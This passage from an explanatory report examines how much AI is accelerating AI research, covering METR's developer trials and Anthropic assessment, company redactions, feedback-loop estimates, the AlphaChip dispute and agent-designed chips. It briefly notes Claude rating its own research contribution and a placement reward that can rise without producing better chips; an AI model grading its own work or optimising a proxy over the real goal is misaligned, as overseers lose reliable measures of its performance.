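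*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that new insights come one after another, so extra agents don't help produce them at all. This is too strong as a general rule, because separate teams can pursue different ideas at the same time and only one has to succeed. Its more useful point is that thinking faster helps even when adding agents doesn't. The estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI corresponds to about 1.2 million copies, each doing the work of 17 people. On a chain of reasoning that can't be split up, only the 17-fold speedup would help, turning a year of thought into about three weeks. A laboratory could also use efficiency gains to run fewer copies at higher speed.

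An experiment takes the same time to run however fast researchers think. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Even with 900 times as much thinking, they mainly expected experiments to hold progress back.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. The ceiling would be the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and better coordination software should raise it. METR's earlier test on NanoGPT can't be used to find the ceiling, because its agents may have run out of easy improvements, which would have stopped a single agent too.

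## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The claim that AI has sped up AI research can mean that AI writes most of the code, that it finishes particular tasks sooner, that each researcher gets more done, or that the models improve faster. These measures can differ widely even within one laboratory. Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code and makes coding, which used to take 40% of researchers' time, five times faster. Work that took 100 hours now takes 68, so researchers get about 1.5 times as much done. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one, software then improves √1.5, or about 1.2, times as fast. If software used to supply half of all progress and bigger training runs the other half, the models improve only 1.1 times as fast.

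| Quantity | In this example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Speed on coding tasks | 5 times |
| Research labour uplift (output per researcher) | 1.5 times |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.1 times |

Of these, the pace of progress matters most for a takeoff and is the hardest to measure. Until late 2026, nearly all the published evidence was about the others.

### Trials with programmers

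METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), the developers took about 20% longer when they used AI. They believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much since then, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant because many of the later figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

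In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). For the new recruits, the estimate was only 4% away from no effect, and the interval included both a speedup and a slowdown. METR did not trust this result, because developers who rely heavily on AI have little reason to join an experiment that sometimes takes it away, or to submit the tasks where losing it would hurt most. The trial was therefore probably missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Finding people willing to work without AI also gets harder as the tools improve. METR thought that AI had probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but it couldn't say by how much, and it started redesigning the experiment.

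### What the companies report

Anthropic found that its engineers' code output stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae reported in October 2026, in an article on the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

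Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. The later figure is a further reason for caution, since code output seems to have grown more than fivefold in a single quarter and nobody has suggested that research did the same.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the uplift implied by eight times as much code. If AI's code is as good and as concise as the code people used to write, the uplift from coding agents is more than twofold in every economic model Kwa considered. For example, if coding makes up half of a researcher's work and σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is one, eight times the code brings √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagreed with the analysis. The assumption that AI's code is as concise is doubtful, since an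 agent can easily write three hundred lines where a person would have written fifty.

Anthropic's other automation figure, the 26% of its AI research and development that Claude led in August, is more closely related to research. Chan and colleagues put the starting point at 1% in March, while Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development gives under 1% in February. In either case, the share rose to 26% in about half a year. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading its own work. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the work went, or whether Claude led the important parts.

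The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is evidence only about individual tasks, because people choose its tasks and judge the results. OpenAI's use of compute may be a better sign of how valuable its agents are to it. The share of its research compute going to coding agents has grown a hundredfold, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. A company that gives chips to agents has fewer left for experiments, whereas it gives up little by answering a survey. OpenAI could still have overestimated how useful its agents are.

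Survey estimates of AI's effect on productivity have risen steeply. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what the question was or how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

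### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's November report on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

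The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of difficulty among the benchmark tasks, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. The public benchmark data are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. METR also drew on other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

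Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to 1.9 when the recent internal models were added. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most employees could use it. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, because by its analysis Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above it. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

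Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's report, listed other explanations for the jump. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have caught up, or it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. METR used its internal data to confidently rule out faster growth in training compute. Catching up is harder to rule out, because METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

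Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations of why including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the wider comparison misleading. The public data don't show which explanation is right, so the error in "twice as fast" may be large.

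AI was mostly helping people do research faster. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### Redactions and commercial interests

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Its redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, and include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers speed up. Publishing it might not resolve the disagreement, because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

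Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The commercial reason for the redactions is believable, because a rival could copy a good training method within weeks. But redacting also lets Anthropic control which evidence about the speed of its research becomes public.

Anthropic's interests push the estimate in both directions. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. That gives the company a reason to prefer estimates slightly below a twofold speedup.

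In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July could plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

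METR needs access to AI companies, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

If the pace in October was twice the old one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more.

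Trying more ideas also takes more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for research. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has good reason to give them K times as much compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test many of their ideas. Labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports that this splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute.

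This assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it, which is probably false when chips are scarce. But for AI to account for the whole 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use. METR may also have counted the extra compute as an effect of AI, since it was only worth buying once AI could produce enough experiments to use it. That is a fair way to explain Anthropic's past year, but it would be a poor guide to a software-driven explosion, in which the supply of chips stays fixed. In Tadepalli's model, tripling both labour and research compute triples the pace of software progress, but tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold.

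### Why a doubled pace could mean a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output far more. The calculation goes like this:

1. AI caused the doubling, and training compute kept growing at its old rate.
2. Capabilities depend on software multiplied by training compute. Since training compute did not speed up, software has to make up the difference, which requires it to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the speedup are uncertain.
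3. Labour and experimental compute are equally important, with σ equal to one, and experimental compute also stayed on its old path. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour uplift must be 4 to 9.
4. Faster progress has used up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour than reaching it did, perhaps ten times as much as researchers could supply without AI.

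The second step is easy to check. If software used to grow at a rate s and training compute at a rate t, the old pace was s + t. If that pace doubles to 2s + 2t while compute still grows at t, software must grow at 2s + t, which is 2 + t/s times its old rate. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 therefore implies that training compute grew 0.5 to 1 times as fast as software. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and that algorithms improve 3-fold. On those figures, software would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast as before, and squaring this gives a labour uplift of 11 before the fourth step.

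The third step is much less secure. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew along with labour, no squaring is needed and an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough. But if labour is a poor substitute for compute, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double research effort, so AI labour alone could not have made software improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find is small by comparison. Suppose r is one and Anthropic's software is now one doubling ahead of the old trend. Maintaining the same pace then takes twice the research effort, which means four times the labour if compute stays on trend. An uplift of 4 to 9 would become 16 to 36.

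The result also depends on the starting point. Replacing the doubled pace with the factor of 1.4 that METR found for all developers lowers the third step's result to about 3. The calculation is therefore good evidence that labour uplift is larger than the change in pace, as long as AI caused most of that change, but the uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to well above 10.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the estimate from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold. That estimate came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The 2025 trial also gives reason to doubt self-reported speedups, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence that either is right.

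Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and typing all sped up. If the uplift is real, it achieves much more than hiring nine more people per researcher would, because people on a larger team would have to divide the work and explain it to one another.

### Could the loop now sustain itself?

Cotra's extrapolation from this acceleration to superintelligence within a year depends on the feedback loop getting stronger. One measure of the loop's strength is the gain per index point. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated this gain at 9%, based on a fourfold uplift over 16 points, but self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, the newer of the two models they compared, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had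 to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

They published this in September, before METR's assessment. If we replace the fourfold uplift with Cotra's tenfold one, the gain becomes 15.5% per point, and the loop seems to have crossed the threshold. But this figure, like the original 9%, covers only labour. If labour and compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour raises effort only 3.2-fold, or 7% per point. On the same assumption, the fourfold uplift gives 4%. The newer data make the loop look considerably stronger, but still only about half as strong as required. The true average is probably a little lower, because Anthropic's models in October were better than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points.

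A loop at half strength can double the pace of progress, because Yudkowsky's sum 1 + k + k² + … equals two when k is one half. In the economists' model, a laboratory with such a loop would eventually progress twice as fast as before if its chips and staff kept growing at their old rates, but it would lose that pace if they stopped growing. METR's estimate is about what such a loop would produce.

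We might also see a doubled pace for a while from a stronger feedback loop, since a pace that is going to rise tenfold has to double first. An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose labour uplift was only 1.5 in April, despite what staff said, and reached 10 in October. Research effort would then have grown about 2.6-fold in six months, and the loop would have been above the threshold if the index rose by fewer than seven points in that time. Anthropic's earlier trend was nearly 14 points a year, so at METR's doubled pace the index would have risen about 13 points and the loop would still have been below the threshold, though the numbers are too uncertain for us to be confident of that.

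Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the loop's strength without relying on self-reported productivity. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget that goes to running AI systems as researchers shows how much they contribute. Older studies suggest that one more index point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. For one point to raise total research effort by 15%, running AI would have to take up at least half of all research spending. Companies don't publish that share, and it can't be inferred from OpenAI's hundredfold increase, which could have started from almost nothing.

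### Have discoveries become more frequent?

If AI has multiplied researchers' output, discoveries should be arriving faster in fields where they can be counted. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this speedup in public records up to August in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). A count of discoveries doesn't depend on self-reports, and it includes both those AI makes alone and those it helps people make.

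Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, which reproduces a study's main findings, reports a sharp acceleration in reported security vulnerabilities, both overall and in particular projects such as cURL, OpenSSL and Firefox. Progress in mathematics had sped up "somewhat", though it is harder to measure objectively. The discovery of optimizations, meaning better algorithms and faster programs, had "not shown a dramatic acceleration".

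Optimization is the category most like AI research, so this is the best public evidence against a large uplift. It is also surprising, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents inside AI companies completing optimization projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements and then slow down, as they did when METR had them speed up the training of NanoGPT. Vulnerabilities may be different because old software contains many of them and checking each one takes little compute.

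The other explanation is secrecy. A company that finds a better way to train its models has good reason not to publish it, and Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. The public record could therefore look flat while progress inside the laboratories speeds up. The data are also imperfect, since AI agents did all the collection and analysis, and METR expects that its checks missed some mistakes. The finding on mathematics is already out of date, because an AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

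## Using AI to design chips

Faster software research still runs on chips that take years to design and build. Krishna, Krishna and Chin report in *Design Conductor* (2026) that the most complex chips take 18 to 36 months to design and cost well over $400 million to bring to market. Their company, Verkor, sells an AI system for designing chips. Designing chips faster would speed up the slowest of the three feedback loops.

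### From specification to tape-out

Designing a chip involves six kinds of work:

1. Architects write a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how fast it should run, and how much power and area it can use.
2. Engineers write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The code describes what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock.
3. A synthesis program turns the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and other components and the connections between them.
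4. Engineers use further programs to place the components on the chip and route the wires.
5. Verification engineers look for differences between the design and its specification, mostly by simulating the chip. They do this throughout the project.
6. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory.

The stages overlap, and their lengths vary widely from chip to chip. If signals arrive too late in a finished layout, for instance, engineers may have to rewrite some of the code and repeat the later stages. Evaluating one placement with commercial software takes many hours, sometimes more than a day. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) wrote that experts using the best existing methods needed several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip.

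Verification limits the schedule most. It takes roughly half of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by Siemens EDA, which sells design tools. That would be 9 to 18 months of an 18- to 36-month project. The simulations are slow, and engineers have to find nearly every error before tape-out because each tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

Even so, the first chips back from the factory usually need corrections. About 30% of projects used to succeed with their first version. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share fell to 24% and then to 14% in the 2024 survey. Siemens EDA found that it was 5% in 2026. An older survey described in SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranked errors in the chip's logic as the most common reason for making a corrected version.

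### How AlphaChip places components

AlphaChip, a system that Google researchers introduced in 2020, treats placement as a game. Its pieces are macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory. A netlist can also contain millions of standard cells, each a small logic gate. Bad placement leads to long wires, which slow the chip down and use more power. One round of the game goes like this:

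1. A program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the area into a grid, typically of about 30 rows and 30 columns.
2. A neural network chooses a grid cell for each macro in turn, starting with the largest.
3. Once all the macros are down, another program places the clusters as if springs joined them. Connected clusters pull together and overlapping ones push apart.
4. The system scores the layout, and training adjusts the network to make moves that lead to good scores more likely.

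Before each move, the network receives the whole netlist as a graph, including the parts already placed. It also receives details of the next macro and a map of the grid cells where that macro would fit without overcrowding.

The reward is zero until the last move, when it becomes

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion)

where λ sets how much congestion matters. To estimate wirelength, the system draws the smallest rectangle around each group of components that need connecting, then adds its width and height. For components at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), this gives 3 + 5 = 8. Congestion measures how much wiring has to pass through the most crowded tenth of the grid. Later versions also put a price on overcrowding.

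This score is only a substitute for the speed, power and size of the finished chip, which are what designers care about. The network needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts. If commercial software took ten hours to evaluate each one, 100,000 would take 114 years of computing.

Google also pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier chips before giving it a new block. On an open-source processor called Ariane, the pre-trained network took 6 hours to produce a layout that a network without pre-training took 48 hours to nearly match.

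Google's strongest claims are in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*. The paper reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat human designs on power, performance and area. Google then used AlphaChip for layouts in three of its AI processors: 10 in the TPU v5e, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium. It also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says these layouts sped up the design of Google's chips but gives no figure for the time saved.

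### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders could not repeat Google's main comparisons because the company did not release the chip blocks it had used. The most thorough outside test is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, heavily revised in 2025). In the first version, AlphaChip did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, and keeps every improvement. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, but does so less often as it goes on.

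Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, drew on that test and an unpublished study from inside Google in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods, on only five blocks, and that its six-hour figure excluded pre-training time. The score also ignored timing, although the paper claimed timing improvements. Markov added that the published method omitted a step in which commercial software supplied initial positions for the components. He also accused the AlphaChip team of misreporting, which they deny. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum by the team in 2024.

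Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the method as the *Nature* paper described it. The test left out pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. It used 26 programs to collect practice layouts instead of 512, and half as many graphics processors. It also stopped some training runs too early and used older chip technologies. In Google's own blind comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with the remaining blocks tied.

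Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written the unpublished Google study. Kahng helped create one of the methods that Google said it had beaten. The Google researchers were defending their own invention.

The revised test addressed most of Google's objections. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained network that Google had released, ran up to 256 collection programs, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros, in an academic version of the 7-nanometre technology.

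| Method | Total length of wiring | Time to place the macros |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 metres | 58 hours, using 8 graphics processors |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 metres | 10 hours |
| Human expert | 6.5 metres | under 12 hours |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 6.1 metres | 39 minutes |

The researchers estimate that AlphaChip would have run about 2.6 times faster on Google's equipment, but would still have been the slowest. In more than half of nine combinations of design and technology, it had lower total timing violations than simulated annealing, though it used more wire in seven of the nine. It also used less wire than the human expert in two of the three versions of Ariane, a smaller design.

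The revised test supports Google on one point. Initial positions from commercial software made little difference to AlphaChip's results, although Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that they improved them noticeably. A more damaging finding is that, among 30 good AlphaChip layouts for Ariane, the score had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the final wiring length and less than 0.1 with timing, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A network could therefore improve its score a lot without producing a faster chip.

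The public evidence is now against the claim that AlphaChip beats the best existing methods. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google did not provide results on public test designs when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

AlphaChip may still work well on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues say that Google would never risk a multi-billion-dollar project to promote a research paper. Markov suggests that companies often test their own tools on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed, but he accepts that AlphaChip may help when engineers revise a block it was trained on. Fifty layouts in three TPUs are good evidence that the method works well enough to use, but not that it is better than the software Google could have bought.

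*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns slowly, and proposes replacing the crude score with a reward learned from human experts' layouts. These layouts reflect considerations, such as power delivery, that wirelength does not measure.

### Agents that write and test hardware code

Even a perfect placement program would leave most of the schedule unchanged. Language models could save more time because they can also write hardware code, build tests and find bugs.

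Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, attempted the whole process. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word specification for a small processor, and in 12 hours it produced a complete layout. It worked as follows:

1. It wrote a design proposal and checked it by tracing example instructions through the processor.
2. It wrote the code for each part, with tests for each.
3. It ran programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, a trusted simulator of the same instruction set, and investigated any difference between them.
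4. It made a layout, found the signals that arrived too late, and rewrote the code responsible.

In one case, the third step revealed a wrong number in the processor's internal storage. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction, after which the processor carried out instructions it should have skipped.

According to design software, the processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the 1.6 in the specification, and score about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Krishna and colleagues do not report manufacturing the chip, and they used an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process instead of a real factory's rules. The processor was also far simpler than a modern AI chip.

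Krishna and colleagues reported that the agent sometimes mistakenly read Verilog like ordinary software, whose lines run one after another, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. When the specification set no limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. They concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide it.

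Two academic projects divided the work between people and AI agents in a similar way. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent wrote a blueprint for each of several small processors, then generated and tested the code, while a human architect helped with debugging. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and suggested directions, and agents did the detailed design and verification. The agents extended a simple processor, using 115 recorded simulations and only four runs on a physical board.

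That board contained an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Measurements on an FPGA are better evidence than simulation alone, because the design has to work on real hardware. They still can't show exactly how fast a dedicated chip would run or how much power it would need.

Researchers are also building harder tests for these agents. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for research on designing hardware and software together, cites two of them. ChipBench tests how well language models help with chip design, and in HSCO-Bench, agents design both the hardware and software of a complete system. A high score on such tests would be encouraging, but an agent's circuits could be correct and still be too slow or too large to be worth making.

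### What the start-ups report

Most of the dramatic results of 2026 come from companies selling design systems. In August, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots and other devices. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in less than two weeks. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA at 250 megahertz, according to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

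Architect Labs also expects Redwood to deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, but it projected this figure from the FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process, and nobody has measured it on a finished Redwood chip. The company describes a small feedback loop in which AI models running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood's timing and code. This is recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, and the company gives no figure for how much the improvements helped.

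Frostbite, a start-up's processor also designed by agents, had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture, according to Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026). TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people picked 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the other 15, so most of the gain carried over to unfamiliar programs. However, a simple core is easy to beat, and the figures still need to be confirmed on a manufactured chip.

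Cognichip says its system cuts design times from months to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and Mirhoseini founded after their work on AlphaChip, wants AI to design the chips that run better AI. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces the release of a relative of the language model behind the company's design platform. Ripple-65B Preview scored 80.5% on a test of command-line work, which is evidence of general programming skill but not of skill at designing chips.

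### From a 30-month cycle to a 13-month one

Suppose a company takes 18 months to design a chip and another 12 to manufacture and install it. If AI cuts the design work to one month, the cycle falls from 30 months to 13. An 18-fold speedup in design therefore makes the whole cycle only 2.3 times faster, and even instant design would leave a cycle of 12 months. Verkor expects a smaller speedup, with teams finishing the most complex designs in three to six months, which would make the cycle 15 to 18 months.

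If each chip doubles the performance of the last and each design begins only after the previous chip is running, cutting design time from 18 months to one raises performance growth from 32% a year to 90%. This assumes that a one-month design improves on its predecessor as much as an 18-month design would.

In practice, companies start each chip before the previous one is finished. Google taped out the three TPUs with AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, 13 months apart. When projects overlap like this, faster design would make new chips more up to date, but might not make them appear more often. Mirhoseini and colleagues complained in 2020 that designers had to guess what AI models would need two to five years later. In the 13-month example, they would have to guess only about a year ahead.

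### Verification and mistakes

The example also assumes that verification speeds up as much as everything else. If verification takes nine of the 18 months of design and AI makes only the other work ten times faster, design still takes 9.9 months and the whole cycle about 22.

An agent can write tests quickly, but the misunderstanding that caused a bug may also make the tests wrong, so they miss it. Design Conductor avoided much of this problem because it could compare its processor with Spike, a trusted simulator. A new kind of AI chip might have no such simulator, so someone would have to write one and check it against the specification. For some properties, a mathematical proof can show that a circuit meets its specification for every possible input, but the specification itself may be wrong.

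Mistakes that survive until tape-out matter more when design is fast. If a corrected version adds four months of manufacturing and testing, a 30-month cycle grows by 13% and a 13-month cycle by 31%. First versions succeed so rarely that a company that rushed verification could easily lose the time it had saved. An agent that found more bugs before tape-out would shorten the cycle even if it designed no new circuits. Chips have also become more complex, so the falling success rate isn't evidence that AI makes designs worse.

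Decades of automation also limit the gains. Engineers already use software for synthesis, placement and wiring, and Cadence's program placed BlackParrot's macros in 39 minutes. Making that program ten times faster would save 35 minutes. AI could save more time between runs, when engineers read the results, change the code or settings and try again. Agents can now do some of this work. Existing automation is therefore a strong reason to expect small gains from AlphaChip, which places macros, but a weaker one for Design Conductor, which uses the existing tools.

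### Would cheap design lead to many specialised chips?

Chip-design start-ups also argue that cheap design would make it worthwhile to build chips that nobody would build today. If a company spends $400 million developing a chip, the development cost is $400 per chip when it sells a million, but $40,000 per chip when it sells 10,000. If AI eliminated every development cost except a $20 million tape-out, the cost per chip at 10,000 sales would fall to $2,000. A laboratory might then order a chip suited to one model design, or even to one stage of training.

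If AI shortens the chip design cycle, there is good reason to expect a greater variety of chips. Specialised chips can do more calculations with the same power because they leave out circuits that their task doesn't need. They lose much of their value if AI researchers change the design of their models, but a shorter design cycle reduces that risk.

The companies that would benefit most may find it hardest to get a working chip. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first versions fail especially often at companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. AI could supply some of the experience these companies lack, though Verkor found that its system worked well only when experienced architects were in charge. AI development would benefit mainly from more computing per chip. More designs would not by themselves increase the number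 of chips, because they would all compete for space in the same factories.

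## Making more and better chips

A laboratory that wants more computing power needs better chips or more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as two feedback loops. In the first, AI improves chip technology, so each new chip does more calculations for the same money or electricity. In the second, AI helps expand chip production, for example by running factories or making the machines that go into them. Faster chip design, the subject of the last section, strengthens the first loop but does little for the second.

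### Solomonoff's model

The oldest formal model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), describes the first loop. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Solomonoff reasoned that if machines added a workforce as large as the human one, the halving time would drop to two years.

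The four-year series described earlier simplifies this model. In Ord's version, AI supplies the labour behind Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power every couple of years. The series assumes that all the AI researchers move to the newest chips at once and at no cost.

Solomonoff's own machines cost money. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Setting A to 0.173 makes x double every four years if the community doesn't grow. As chips get cheaper, each dollar buys more AI researchers, whose work lowers the price of chips further.

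The model reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much delays the explosion by only about 17 years because human researchers keep making chips cheaper in the meantime. Solomonoff expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then give an R of 0.1.

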